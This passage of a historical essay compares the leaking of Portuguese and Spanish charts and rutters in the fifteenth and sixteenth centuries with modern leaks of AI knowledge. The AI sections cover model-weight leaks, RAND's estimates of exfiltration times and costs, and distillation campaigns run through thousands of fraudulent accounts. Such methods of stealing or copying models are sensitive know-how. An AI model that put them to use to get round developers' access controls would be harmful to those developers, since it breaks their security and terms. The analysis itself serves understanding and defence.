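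Homem's exclusive arrangement did not extend to every chartmaker, and foreigners could still buy maps in Lisbon ninety years after Cantino's purchase. In 1592 the Houtman brothers, sent by the Dutch geographer Petrus Plancius, bought maps of Asia and America from the Lisbon chartmaker Bartolomeu de Lasso.

The most expensive purchase on record is also the least certain. Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa, a Spanish navigator who had pursued Francis Drake, said that Drake carried a chart he had bought in Lisbon for 800 ducats. In August 1579, while Drake was still at sea, the president of the Council of the Indies told Philip II that Drake had spent several days in Lisbon before his voyage, learning the route from India. By November the Spanish court was writing that he had spent almost two years there, studying the South Sea and the Strait of Magellan. Spanish accounts of Drake's stay changed so much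 in three months that they are poor evidence for the exact price of a chart he bought there.

Drake seems to have had an important chart of some kind, because he presented one to Elizabeth I, and in 1580 the Spanish ambassador in London complained that he had not managed to see it. Spain's council sensibly wanted its ambassador in Lisbon to find the chartmaker and buy another copy, so that it would at least know what Drake knew, but he apparently failed.

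### Diplomats, port officials and captured ships

Spies working from an embassy were better protected than la Cosa had been. In December 1569 Philip II instructed Juan de Borja, his new ambassador in Lisbon, to use "dissimulation" to acquire all the important geographical knowledge he could. Borja brought Juan Bautista Gesio, a Neapolitan at the Spanish court. Within a year Borja reported that he had someone working on charts and rutters and was studying the subject himself.

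Gesio returned to Madrid in 1573 with a collection that included charts, several Portuguese rutters, two accounts of Magellan's voyage, a manuscript on Brazil, João de Castro's sailing directions for the Red Sea, and the *Esmeraldo de Situ Orbis*, a navigational and geographical work that Duarte Pacheco Pereira had written in the first years of the century. Pereira's manuscript had taken more than sixty years to reach Spain by this route, and much of its information about the African coast can hardly have been new by then. The king's officials examined the collection, and in 1574 the cosmographer Juan López de Velasco recommended copying part of it for the library of the Escorial, the royal monastery near Madrid, but nobody made the copies.

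The Spanish cosmographer Alonso de Santa Cruz claimed that Castro had given him copies of his directions during a visit to Lisbon in 1545 and warned him to show them to nobody in Portugal. If that is true, Gesio spent years obtaining something that a Spanish royal cosmographer already had. Santa Cruz may have kept the copies to himself, but the historian Luís de Albuquerque suspected that Castro never gave him any.

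Gesio had diplomatic cover, but his main Portuguese helper, the cartographer Luís Jorge de Barbuda, did not. When Barbuda tried to leave for Spain with Borja and Gesio, the Portuguese king had him arrested at the border. He spent two years in prison for treason and entered Philip's service only in 1579. Earlier, in 1563, André Freire, the son of a Portuguese royal cosmographer, had lost the right to sell instruments in Seville after someone accused him of copying the *padrón real* and sending it to Portugal. Little else is known about the accusation.

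Officials could also take documents from travellers. Andrés de Urdaneta, a Basque navigator, landed in Lisbon in 1536, eleven years after leaving Spain with an expedition to the Moluccas. Portuguese officials seized the letters and book he was carrying from the Spanish commander there, along with his own notes, some rutters and probably charts. When Urdaneta went to the court at Évora to complain, the Spanish ambassador told him to drop the matter and gave him a horse to escape to Spain. The ambassador had reported to Charles V that Urdaneta knew everything in the papers "as a man who has been there", so getting him home mattered more than recovering them. The seizure gave Portugal a copy of Spain's information without depriving Spain of much of it. Urdaneta later used what he knew to help find the return route from the Philippines to Mexico.

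Spanish officials did the same. In 1513 the Casa confiscated all the papers aboard a Portuguese caravel coming from the island of San Juan, and the king ordered them sent to court by the first available messenger. In 1557 the king ordered an inspector at the Casa to send the Council of the Indies a chart and an astrolabe taken from a Portuguese man. A prosecutor in Seville had said they were "ours". Moreno Madrid suspects this claim may have been an excuse for collecting a foreign chart, though he cannot prove it.

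Capturing a ship could yield an entire expedition's records. The *Trinidad*, one of Magellan's ships, left the Moluccas in April 1522 to cross the Pacific to the Spanish settlements at Panama, but had to turn back. António de Brito, the Portuguese captain in the Moluccas, then seized it. (Vila-Santa dates the seizure to 1521, but the ship had not yet left for home then.) He found charts by two of Seville's best makers, instructions for working out the longitude of the Moluccas, and the astronomer Andrés de San Martín's diary, with all his measurements from the voyage. Brito also held the ship's captain, master and pilot, and advised his king to have them killed because they knew the Pacific route. The papers helped a Portuguese official write an account of the voyage and later reached the chronicler João de Barros in Lisbon.

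Vila-Santa concludes that Portugal used most of the Spanish knowledge it acquired to put pressure on Spain in negotiations, and seldom used it to plan its own voyages. Gesio's documents also strengthened Spain's case over the Moluccas. Stolen charts were often more useful in legal disputes than in navigation for governments that were already making ocean voyages.

### What the charts cost

La Cosa's charts cost 3.5 ducats each, and Cantino's cost 12. In the 1510s Spain's Casa paid Francisco de Aguiar, a minor but regular informant in Portugal, 15,000 maravedís a year, or 40 ducats, which is more than three times the price of Cantino's chart. McIntosh estimates that 12 ducats would be about $1,700 in 2018 money, which is close to the value of the gold in the coins. He also says that they equalled more than a century of an average worker's income, but that cannot be right if a minor informant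 earned 40 ducats a year.

Twelve ducats seems a reasonable price for a very large, richly painted chart, given that plain ones cost three or four. It would be low payment for a crime that could lead to execution, which is another reason to think Cantino bought the chart from a workshop in the normal way. This isn't conclusive, because the recorded price might leave out a bribe.

These prices had little to do with what the knowledge was worth. When Charles V gave up his claim to the Moluccas in the Treaty of Saragossa, Portugal paid him 350,000 ducats, enough to buy about 29,000 charts at the price of the Cantino planisphere. Chart buyers were paying for parchment, paint and the chartmaker's time, plus perhaps something for his risk. The duke had no ocean-going fleet that could use the chart he bought. If Drake really paid 800 ducats, he paid 67 times as much as Cantino. Inflation would account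 for part of the difference, and the seller may also have charged more because he knew Drake meant to use the chart.

### AI files that left their owners

AI developers have lost both technical documents and weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents. In March 2024 US prosecutors accused him of copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, beginning in May 2022, while he was secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing secrets intending or knowing that a foreign government will benefit, so prosecutors did not have to show that one had used the files.

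The files Ding took were more like a collection of rutters than a chart. They could help someone build and run systems for training models, but that person would still have to do the training. According to prosecutors, Google first caught him uploading files in December 2023, about nineteen months after he began.

Weights have leaked too. In 2024, RAND knew of one definite leak of a leading model and a second that was arguable. The first was LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. The second was a version of a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both models are long obsolete. Both leaks came through people outside the company who had been trusted with the weights,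 much as a Portuguese chart could leak through a Lisbon workshop, and neither required anyone to break into the developer's systems.

Both leaks became known because somebody put the files online. A government or competitor that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet. The victim might not notice, because copying leaves the original file in place, and a company that did notice might keep the theft secret to avoid alarming customers and investors. RAND found no public evidence for a few of the advanced attack methods on its list, but included them because several experts testified that states had used them. The small number of publicly known thefts is therefore weak evidence that weights are safe.

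The history of charts has a similar gap. Historians know about Cantino's purchase from his letter to the duke, la Cosa's from the Casa's accounts, and Gesio's from a report by a Spanish official. The best evidence in each case comes from the side that received the documents. Lisbon's own records would give a much more reassuring picture, and anyone in 1510 who had used public information to count the leaks would have missed most of them. Any modern equivalents of those letters and accounts are in the files of intelligence agencies and rival companies.

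### Copying a chart and copying weights

Someone copying a borrowed chart had to choose between speed and completeness. In 1567 Guido de Lavezaris, a Spanish official in the Philippines, persuaded some Portuguese to lend him a map and a chart. He "quickly" had a copy made of only the part of the chart covering the area Spain claimed, added notes by one of his pilots, and sent the result to the king. A chartmaker working from a copy like this would repeat its mistakes and probably add some of his own.

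The copies also went out of date, because a leaked chart gave a rival only what Lisbon knew when it was copied. McIntosh finds that ideas from the Cantino chart about the New World and South Asia still appeared on German maps more than a hundred years later, although ships had been bringing back better information all that time.

Stolen weights also go out of date, because the developer trains new models while the thief's copy doesn't change. In other respects, weights are much better to steal than charts were. A digital copy can be identical to the original, although the leaked Mistral model was a compressed version, so even a digital leak can lose some quality. Unlike the buyer of a chart, the thief doesn't need a pilot. RAND lists only two things that someone with the weights needs to run the model: computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together.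 A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the files.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that rate, $78 million would pay for nearly 12 trillion words of output. These figures are for an old model, but they show how much more a weight thief saves than a merchant with a stolen rutter, who avoided the cost of exploration but still had to pay for the whole voyage.

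The size of model weights is the defender's main advantage, because it makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice or block. Frontier models took up terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected them to grow. A terabyte would take 93 days to leave through a connection limited to one megabit a second, but only about 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second, a speed that data centres commonly exceed. It also fits on a pocket-sized drive. The architecture is much smaller, and RAND points out that an engineer could memorise it and leave with it.

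A developer can also decide how many complete copies exist, although each extra site that serves customers adds another copy to protect. The Portuguese crown came closest to this when it reserved Homem's work for itself. A developer loses much of its control when it gives the files to researchers or business partners, as Meta and Mistral found, and it can then do little to get them back. Portuguese officials could confiscate Urdaneta's papers at the dock in Lisbon, but Meta had no way to collect LLaMA from everyone who had downloaded it.

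## What rivals learned through permitted access and print

Jan Huygen van Linschoten, a young Dutchman, brought home more Portuguese sailing directions than any buyer or thief is known to have obtained, and he probably had permission to read most of them. He worked as a clerk to the archbishop of Goa, the capital of Portuguese Asia, from 1583. An Amsterdam publisher later printed what he had collected.

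### The archbishop's clerk

Linschoten grew up in the port of Enkhuizen, where his family ran a tavern and his father lent money to shipowners. In his book, quoted in the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Jan Huyghen van Linschoten*, he wrote that as a child he took "no small delight" in histories and strange adventures. At sixteen he followed his older stepbrothers to Seville to learn a trade. He moved to Lisbon after Philip II of Spain took the Portuguese throne in 1580, and by 1583 he spoke Spanish and Portuguese. That year a new archbishop, Vicente da Fonseca, was leaving for Goa with a household of forty. Linschoten got a place through one of his brothers, who had a post in the same fleet and whose patron was friendly with one of the king's secretaries.

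Vila-Santa thinks Linschoten began as Archbishop Fonseca's accountant and rose to be his secretary. By 1587 he had a better salary and the keys to the archbishop's coffers. He also knew the viceroy's palace well enough to describe its paintings and how bare it looked between viceroys. Fonseca governed Goa briefly in 1583–84 and again in 1585, so officials would have had little reason to turn his secretary away. The palace probably held rutters to be copied and issued to captains and pilots, as the Armazéns did in Lisbon.

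In his chapter for the volume by Ribeiro and colleagues, Vila-Santa counts 67 rutters in the collection Linschoten published, 63 from Portuguese sources and four from Spanish ones. He traces them to several places.

| Route | Probable source |
|---|---|
| Lisbon to Goa and back | Official copies in the viceroy's palace |
| China and Japan (nearly half the collection) | Dirck Gerritsz Pomp, a Dutch gunner who had sailed to Japan on a Portuguese ship |
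| Mexico to Manila, Manila to Macau, and Macau back to Mexico | Reports by Francisco Gali, a Spanish navigator, in a copy sent to the viceroy |
| Brazil and the Spanish Caribbean | A Portuguese chartmaker's work and seamen's manuscripts, seen in the Azores |
| Angola and the Strait of Magellan | A printed interview with a Portuguese envoy, and the account of a pilot whom Drake had captured |

Linschoten himself said he copied Gali's rutters in the viceroy's palace. Most of the other entries are inferences, and historians disagree about the most important one. The biographer Charles McKew Parr thought Linschoten got the India rutters in the Azores, from Portuguese who resented the Spanish conquest of their islands. Another writer suggested that the famous pilot Vicente Rodrigues gave them to him in India. Vila-Santa doubts this, because Rodrigues would have risked execution.

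Linschoten learned about places he had never visited by asking people who had. A Portuguese captain imprisoned in Goa told him about the Banda Islands, and a Flemish correspondent wrote to him about Bengal. A jeweller friend probably drafted his chapters on precious stones. He wanted to go to China and Japan with Pomp in 1584, but he did not have the 300 ducats he needed.

In 1587 Fonseca quarrelled with the viceroy over money and authority and sailed for Portugal to complain. He died on the way, and the news reached Goa in September 1588. This left Linschoten an unemployed foreigner with a large collection of sensitive notes, in a city where the Inquisition had already driven out other Dutchmen. He found a job overseeing the pepper on a ship bound for Lisbon, and the governor signed his papers. Linschoten later admitted that he had let people believe he was coming back.

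The ship stopped in the Azores, where he stayed for two years to help recover the cargo of a wreck. Spain was at war with the Dutch, yet the Spanish governor let him ride around the island of Terceira, which even the islanders could not do, and asked him to map its main town. Linschoten drew the map and kept a copy for himself. He spent seven months of 1592 in Lisbon and reached Enkhuizen before the end of the year. (Vila-Santa gives September in one account and December in the other.)

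### A manual for sailing to Asia

In 1594 Philip closed Spanish and Portuguese ports to Dutch ships, so Dutch merchants needed their own way to reach Asian markets. That same year the publisher Cornelis Claesz signed a contract with the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, to bring out Linschoten's book. Claesz had fled Antwerp when Philip's troops retook it, and he published whatever might help Dutch ships reach other continents.

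Several people turned the notes into a manual. Bernardus Paludanus, a physician who collected natural specimens, added notes on plants and trade goods. Petrus Plancius contributed maps based on ones the Houtman brothers had bought for him in Lisbon. Claesz added port coordinates, instructions for using the compass, and questions and answers for sailors. Somebody, perhaps Linschoten, changed latitudes, currents, tides and stopping places in the rutters. For the chapters on Africa and America, Claesz lent the team books by Spanish authors, including José de Acosta and Pedro de Medina.

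Claesz printed the sailing directions first, in 1595, so that Cornelis de Houtman could carry them on the first Dutch voyage to Asia round the Cape. The complete *Itinerario* followed in 1596. It advised Dutch captains to sail to Java, where the Portuguese had no fortress, instead of straight to India.

The book soon spread beyond the Netherlands. Translations appeared in English in 1598, Latin in 1599, German in 1600 and French in 1610, and perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 copies circulated during the seventeenth century. Richard Hakluyt, who collected and published English voyages, had pressed for the English translation and reprinted some of the rutters in his own collection. Elizabeth I had earlier forbidden him to print an account of Drake's voyage round the world, but he later took one from Linschoten's book.

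By the time Linschoten died in 1611, the *Itinerario* was out of date for Dutch captains, who brought back newer information from every voyage. It was still useful to the English, who knew less about Asia. Although the Dutch had gained much from the book's leaked information, in 1619 the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602 to run the Asian trade, banned any reprint for fear that English competitors would go on using the book against it. An English translation had been out for 21 years, so the ban could do little except keep new Dutch copies off the market.

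### Was Linschoten a spy?

Vila-Santa rejects many writers' assumption that the Dutch sent Linschoten to steal Portuguese secrets, partly because nobody has found a letter recruiting him. When Linschoten left home in 1579, the Dutch rebels were fighting for survival and had no plan for voyages to Asia. In Goa he lived in the household of a man with authority over the Inquisition. A secret Protestant would have found it very hard to deceive this man for years, and Linschoten seems to have converted to Calvinism only in 1595.

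His behaviour does not fit a mission either. He considered settling in India permanently, hoped for promotion if Fonseca came back, and spent months in Lisbon before going home. As late as 1596 he sent his map of the Azorean town to Cristóvão de Moura, the Portuguese nobleman who owned the island. Vila-Santa suggests that Fonseca had asked him to compile a description of Asia for Philip II, who loved to collect information about his empire. That would explain both the open access and why his view of Goa carries the coat of arms of Philip's viceroy in Portugal. Vila-Santa prefers to call him a broker who carried knowledge between two societies and rewrote it to suit whichever one would reward him.

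The argument that Linschoten was not a spy is stronger than the argument that he had a royal commission. No known Portuguese or Spanish document mentions him directly, so the commission is inferred from his position, his drawings and what Philip is known to have wanted. He was also not entirely open with his employers. He misled people about returning to India, and Vila-Santa believes he must have bribed dockers to get his chest aboard.

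His motives made little practical difference to the Portuguese. A better search for Dutch agents would probably have missed him, because he had no mission to discover. They could have stopped him from copying the rutters or inspected his papers when he left, but his patron wanted him to see documents and a governor was willing to sign for his departure.

### What the *Itinerario* added

Utrecht University's *'Itinerario' by Jan Huygen van Linschoten* gives the book too much credit when it calls it the "key to the East" and says it allowed the Dutch East India Company to grow rich so quickly. European merchants already knew which goods came from Asia and roughly what they were worth. Giovanni Battista Ramusio, an Italian geographer, had printed Duarte Barbosa's Portuguese description of Asia in the 1550s. Garcia de Orta's book on Indian drugs, printed in Goa with an archbishop's approval,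 had been on sale since 1563, and Linschoten owned a copy. Rumours of declining Portuguese power in Asia were also common by the 1580s.

The rutters were the main novelty. Other foreigners had obtained some, as Gesio did for Spain in the early 1570s, but Vila-Santa knows of nobody before Linschoten who had acquired so many. Having everything in one place was also new. A merchant could read which ports sold pepper, when and how to sail to them, what coins and weights they used, and where the Portuguese were weak. Much of this was harmless or well known on its own, but together it was enough to plan a voyage.

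Houtman's expedition had sources besides the rutters. The historian Erik Odegard has studied a manuscript in Amsterdam that seems to come from the Houtmans' 1592 mission to Lisbon, and Vila-Santa reports that it contains route information missing from the *Itinerario*. Without Linschoten, the Dutch would probably still have sailed for Asia in the 1590s, but with poorer directions, and perhaps nobody would have printed a comparable set for some years. His larger effect may have been on the English and French, who had no part in the Lisbon mission but could buy the book.

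### The books Spain printed and the one it stopped

Spanish authors published navigation manuals with the crown's approval. Martín Cortés dedicated his textbook of 1551 to Charles V and put the emperor's arms on the front. It covers the movements of the sun and moon, tides and storms, and explains how to draw a chart and how to make an astrolabe and a cross-staff, a sighting stick for measuring the height of a star. Cortés boasted of revealing knowledge that many had kept hidden. Richard Eden translated the book into English in 1561, and it went through at least six English editions by the end of the century. Medina's manual of 1545 went through around twenty editions in France.

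The manuals mostly taught methods, while the oath the government made pilots swear, not to lend their charts to foreigners, protected details of particular coasts and routes. Sandman notes that Medina and Cortés printed only schematic charts, and that working charts stayed almost entirely in manuscript.

Spain may also have expected the books to improve its own pilots, whose ignorance Cortés complained about. Carmo Lacerda, in the volume by Ribeiro and colleagues, doubts that many pilots could use them, because Cortés's book is long, learned and full of Latin phrases. It seems better suited to classrooms and educated readers on land. If so, Spain's rivals could use the textbook about as well as its own seamen could.

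English sailors soon added to what they had learned. John Davis, who had searched the Arctic for a passage to Asia, published *The Seaman's Secrets* in 1594. The book is structured much like the Iberian manuals, but it describes a new version of the cross-staff that Davis designed. The user turned his back to the sun and measured its height from a shadow, so he did not have to stare into the glare.

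The Council of the Indies was stricter with Juan Escalante de Mendoza, an experienced captain on the route to the Americas. In 1575 he finished his *Itinerario de navegación*, written as a conversation between a pilot and an educated questioner. The Nautical Archaeology Digital Library's *Itinerario de Navegacion de los Mares y Tierras Occidentales* describes the work's three books. The first follows the river from Seville to the sea and discusses shipbuilding, the second gives the routes to Mexico and Panama, and the third covers the voyage home, including shipwrecks and privateers.

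Escalante's book was much closer to a rutter than Cortés's manual was, and the Council refused permission to print it. Escalante replied that foreigners already had all of Spain's nautical knowledge. He had a reason to exaggerate, because he wanted his book published, but the English were taking charts and rutters from the Spanish ships they captured. The Council also lost control of the book's contents in less than twenty years. The manuscript circulated so widely that in 1593 Philip II had to forbid people to distribute it. The text was not printed until 1880, when it appeared in a collection.

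Authors could also publish outside Spain, beyond the Council's control. Juan González de Mendoza published his book on China in Rome, and it impressed Linschoten, who read it after his return. Luís Jorge de Barbuda, Gesio's former helper, was already in Philip's service when he supplied the Antwerp mapmaker Abraham Ortelius with a map of China in 1584.

### Research papers and open weights

AI developers publish methods too. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, in a paper anyone could read. Companies have good reason to allow this, because publishing helps them hire researchers, who want credit for their work, and because rivals who test an idea may improve it, as Davis did with the cross-staff.

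As AI models became more valuable, companies published less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. This resembles the Spanish division between methods and routes. A competitor can learn from papers how a transformer works, but often not which data to use, in what order, or which promising ideas failed.

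Open-weight releases give away much more. In July 2023, a few months after LLaMA leaked, Meta released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted the licence. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have also released the weights of their leading models, which trail the best closed ones by some months. A developer may release weights to attract users and outside programmers, or to weaken competitors who charge for access.

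Downloading a model with published weights is like buying the printed *Itinerario*, in that the publisher meant people to have it and cannot get the copies back. A developer who downloads the model can also use it to train other models.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer learn from a model without having its weights. The stronger model is usually called the teacher, and the model in training is called the student. The developer writes many prompts covering the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty programs, then sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It discards the bad answers, for example by running each program to see whether it works, and trains the student on the rest.

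During this training, the student learns to predict the teacher's answers one piece at a time. For an answer of *n* words (strictly tokens, which are often parts of words), the training software calculates an error score,

error = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where each *p* is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's actual next word, given the prompt and the words before it. The software then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the score. If the student at first gives the right word a 10 per cent chance, that word adds 2.3 to the error. At 80 per cent it adds only 0.22. Over many thousands of answers, the student picks up habits that also help with new questions, such as checking a calculation before giving the result.

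A developer with full access to the teacher can learn more from it than a customer who sees only the finished text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the 2015 paper that made the method well known, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which show how likely the teacher rated each wrong answer. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model.

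Distillation is itself a legitimate technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

The public dispute began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this, but neither he nor OpenAI gave figures at the time.

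DeepSeek answered the charge later that year, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained the underlying model on web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other companies' AI. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature*'s reporters that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories' attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's method suggested to him that it could work well enough without them.

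The accusations became more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and had found ways round access restrictions. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning, but did not publicly name a company responsible.

Anthropic gave the largest figures. On 23 February it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each to look like a busy customer's. Anthropic does not allow the use of its services in China (The Hacker News, 2026). *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* lists over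 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek on reasoning.

Anthropic competes with all three companies, and only it has the account records, so outsiders largely have to trust its identification of the culprits. AI developers have also taken knowledge from others, as the Iberians did. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

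### How much distillation helps

Early research suggested that distillation was often disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges at first rated the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's confident style but gained little ability on tasks their training examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that developers would do better to improve the underlying model than to imitate a proprietary one.

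DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports a more favourable result. DeepSeek separately tested two ways of training the same open-weight model, which had 32 billion weights. The model solved 47 per cent of the questions in a difficult American mathematics competition after training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and 72.6 per cent after training instead on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. So a model that is already fairly capable can gain a lot from training on a stronger model's answers, at least in subjects where its developer can filter out the wrong ones.

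Compared with those 800,000 examples, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek look modest, and MiniMax's 13 million look substantial. The comparison is rough, because a single coding task can take many exchanges and a developer might discard most of what it collects. Even 13 million exchanges would not replace the initial training of a large model, which uses trillions of words. They would be more useful near the end of training, when the developer trains an already capable model to carry out difficult tasks.

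The teacher's reasoning can be especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Some developers therefore hide it or show customers only a summary. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that the security firm Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. That could make distillation cheaper, so hiding the text may not be enough.

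Distillation resembles Linschoten's case only loosely. When Linschoten copied a rutter, he took the secret itself, and a careful copy would guide a ship as well as the original. A distilled model contains none of the teacher's weights, and its developer does not learn how the teacher was built. It only approximates the teacher's skills and may fail on questions nobody thought to ask the teacher. Distillation is closer to what Linschoten did when he questioned captains about places he had never seen and wrote his own account from their answers.

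The cases also differ in permission. Linschoten's employer apparently wanted him to read the rutters, while Anthropic says the accounts it found broke its rules from the start. Anthropic's ordinary customers are closer to Linschoten's position, since they may use the answers but not train a competing model on them. Unlike Goa, the developer of the copied model can watch the questions arrive and close an account before the copying is finished. But Linschoten could not go back to Goa for the latest rutters, whereas a student model's developer who can open another account can start questioning the next model on the day it is released.

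## Did the secrecy work? What historians dispute

Cantino, Gesio and Linschoten each took Portuguese knowledge abroad, yet for much of the twentieth century many historians believed that Portugal had hidden its discoveries well. Vila-Santa finds that writers in English have generally assumed that the secrecy worked fairly well until shortly before Philip II took the Portuguese throne in 1580. The idea owes most to the Portuguese historian Jaime Cortesão.

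### Jaime Cortesão's thesis

Cortesão worked on the idea from the 1920s and published his fullest statement of it in 1960 as *A Política de Sigilo nos Descobrimentos* ("The Policy of Secrecy in the Discoveries"). He argued that Prince Henry, who sponsored voyages down the African coast until his death in 1460, was already concealing them, and that John II, king from 1481 to 1495, perfected the system. Alves (2018), in *Reconsiderações Historiográficas sobre a Teoria do Sigilo de Jaime Cortesão*, explains that Cortesão thought the main motive was commercial. Portugal hoped to break the hold of Venice and the Mamluk sultans of Egypt on the spice trade, and did not want to warn them or Castile.

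His main evidence was what the royal chroniclers left out. Rui de Pina's official chronicle of John II's reign doesn't mention that Bartolomeu Dias rounded the Cape of Good Hope in 1488. Pina's chronicle of an earlier king, Duarte, has nothing about discoveries, and his chronicle of Afonso V has only one chapter on them. The surviving text of the main account of Henry's voyages, Gomes Eanes de Zurara's *Chronicle of Guinea*, is disjointed, and Cortesão concluded that censors had cut it. He dated the start of this censorship to 1454. He believed the censored material included accounts of overland journeys to India, voyages west of the Azores, and a discovery of Brazil before 1448, more than fifty years before the first recorded Portuguese landing there.

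Cortesão thought the crown controlled charts as closely as chronicles, which would explain why no Portuguese charts survive from Henry's time. He also cited the crown's laws as evidence of secrecy. The crown banned charts of Africa beyond the Congo and, according to Cortesão, banned selling foreigners caravels, the light ships used for exploration. It let some foreign specialists work in Portugal but kept them away from navigation.

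He concluded from all this that the policy had worked, since Portugal entered the sixteenth century holding the richest sources of wealth then known. He also believed it had hidden whole voyages from later historians. The Biblioteca Nacional de Portugal quotes him as saying there were "other hidden Lusiads", meaning feats to match Vasco da Gama's voyage, the subject of Luís de Camões's epic poem *The Lusiads*.

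The book came out for the 500th anniversary of Henry's death, which the Portuguese dictatorship was using to defend its colonies against international criticism. Cortesão was an unlikely contributor because he had helped lead a failed uprising against the military government in 1927 and spent most of the next thirty years in exile. Alves thinks the thesis suited the regime anyway because it made the old empire look efficient. That may help explain its appeal but does not make the thesis false.

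### What missing documents can prove

Duarte Leite, a mathematician and historian, attacked the thesis in a series of newspaper articles in 1936 and continued to do so for years afterward. He called it romance rather than history and, borrowing a remark he attributed to Leibniz, said that the good things in it were not new and the new things were not good.

Zurara's chronicle may be disjointed for reasons other than censorship. The historian João Franco Machado presented two rival explanations alongside Cortesão's claim that censors had cut it. Costa Pimpão thought someone had later merged two of Zurara's works, and Leite thought Zurara often did not know what had happened. Costa Pimpão also pointed out that Zurara was writing about chivalrous deeds in Guinea, so he had little reason to describe the discovery of islands or journeys to India. Pina finished his chronicles after the Portuguese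 had reached their main goals in the Atlantic, when there was little left to hide.

The thesis is weakest where Cortesão used silence as evidence that an unrecorded voyage took place. Francisco Contente Domingues, a historian of Portuguese navigation, objected in 1990 that nobody could check such a claim, because whenever a document was missing its supporters found proof of secrecy. Probability theory shows what is wrong with this. When a historian looks for a record of a voyage and finds none,

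odds of a secret voyage afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of no record if the voyage happened ÷ chance of no record if it did not).

Forgeries aside, a voyage that never happened leaves no record, so the chance of finding no record is 1 if there was no voyage. If there was one, the chance is at most 1. A missing document can therefore never make a secret voyage more likely, and even perfect concealment would only leave the odds unchanged. To raise them, a historian needs positive evidence, such as a payment to the crew, a coastline on a later map, or an order to keep quiet.

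Some supporters of the thesis argued that John II turned Columbus down because he already knew of land in the west. Alves asks why, if so, the king did not claim it first. One possible answer is that in 1494 he insisted on moving the pope's dividing line farther west, which put part of Brazil on Portugal's side. But he may have wanted only more sea room for ships going round Africa.

Documents also disappear for ordinary reasons. In his 1958 lecture *A política de sigilo dos monarcas portuguêses da época dos descobrimentos marítimos*, the historian Marcondes de Souza mocked the excuse Portuguese historians gave when asked to prove that their countrymen had reached a place first. They said that the Spanish had carried the papers off to Salamanca after 1580, and that time and the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 had destroyed the rest. But the earthquake and the fires that followed did destroy archives.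 This weakens Cortesão's case, because the loss of a document in 1755 is not evidence that anyone hid it three centuries earlier.

Wear, damp and routine replacement are enough to explain the loss of Spanish pilots' charts, which licensed makers sold openly. Alegria and colleagues regard claims about Henry's support for chartmaking as little more than speculation, since no charts survive from his time. The claim that he hid charts is speculative for the same reason.

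### Foreigners in Portugal and news abroad

Other critics showed that knowledge escaped. Bailey Diffie, an American historian, answered the thesis in 1969 by pointing to the foreigners who moved freely in Portugal. Henry himself recruited Italians. The Venetian Alvise Cadamosto, the Genoese Antoniotto Usodimare and three men of the Noli family got to know Guinea through his voyages, and Leite noted that they also learned about Portuguese rutters, charts and methods. Henry could have sworn them to silence, but if he meant to hide everything, hiring them was an odd choice.

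News of Dias's voyage also spread quickly. Dias returned in December 1488, and the German mapmaker Henricus Martellus showed his discoveries on a map of 1489 or 1490. Pina's silence could not have hidden the Cape from anyone who had seen that map.

Guido di Tommaso Detti, a Florentine merchant living in Lisbon, reported King Manuel's confiscation order of 1499. He thought the king might well carry it out, but predicted that "everything will become known all the same". Accounts of the first Portuguese voyages to India survive in Italy. Luís de Albuquerque concluded in 1972 that sensitive Portuguese knowledge had gone freely to Italy from the early sixteenth century, in the mailbags of ambassadors and spies. The same year, António Banha de Andrade published two volumes on how news of the discoveries spread through Europe up to 1521, mainly to Italy, Germany and Spain.

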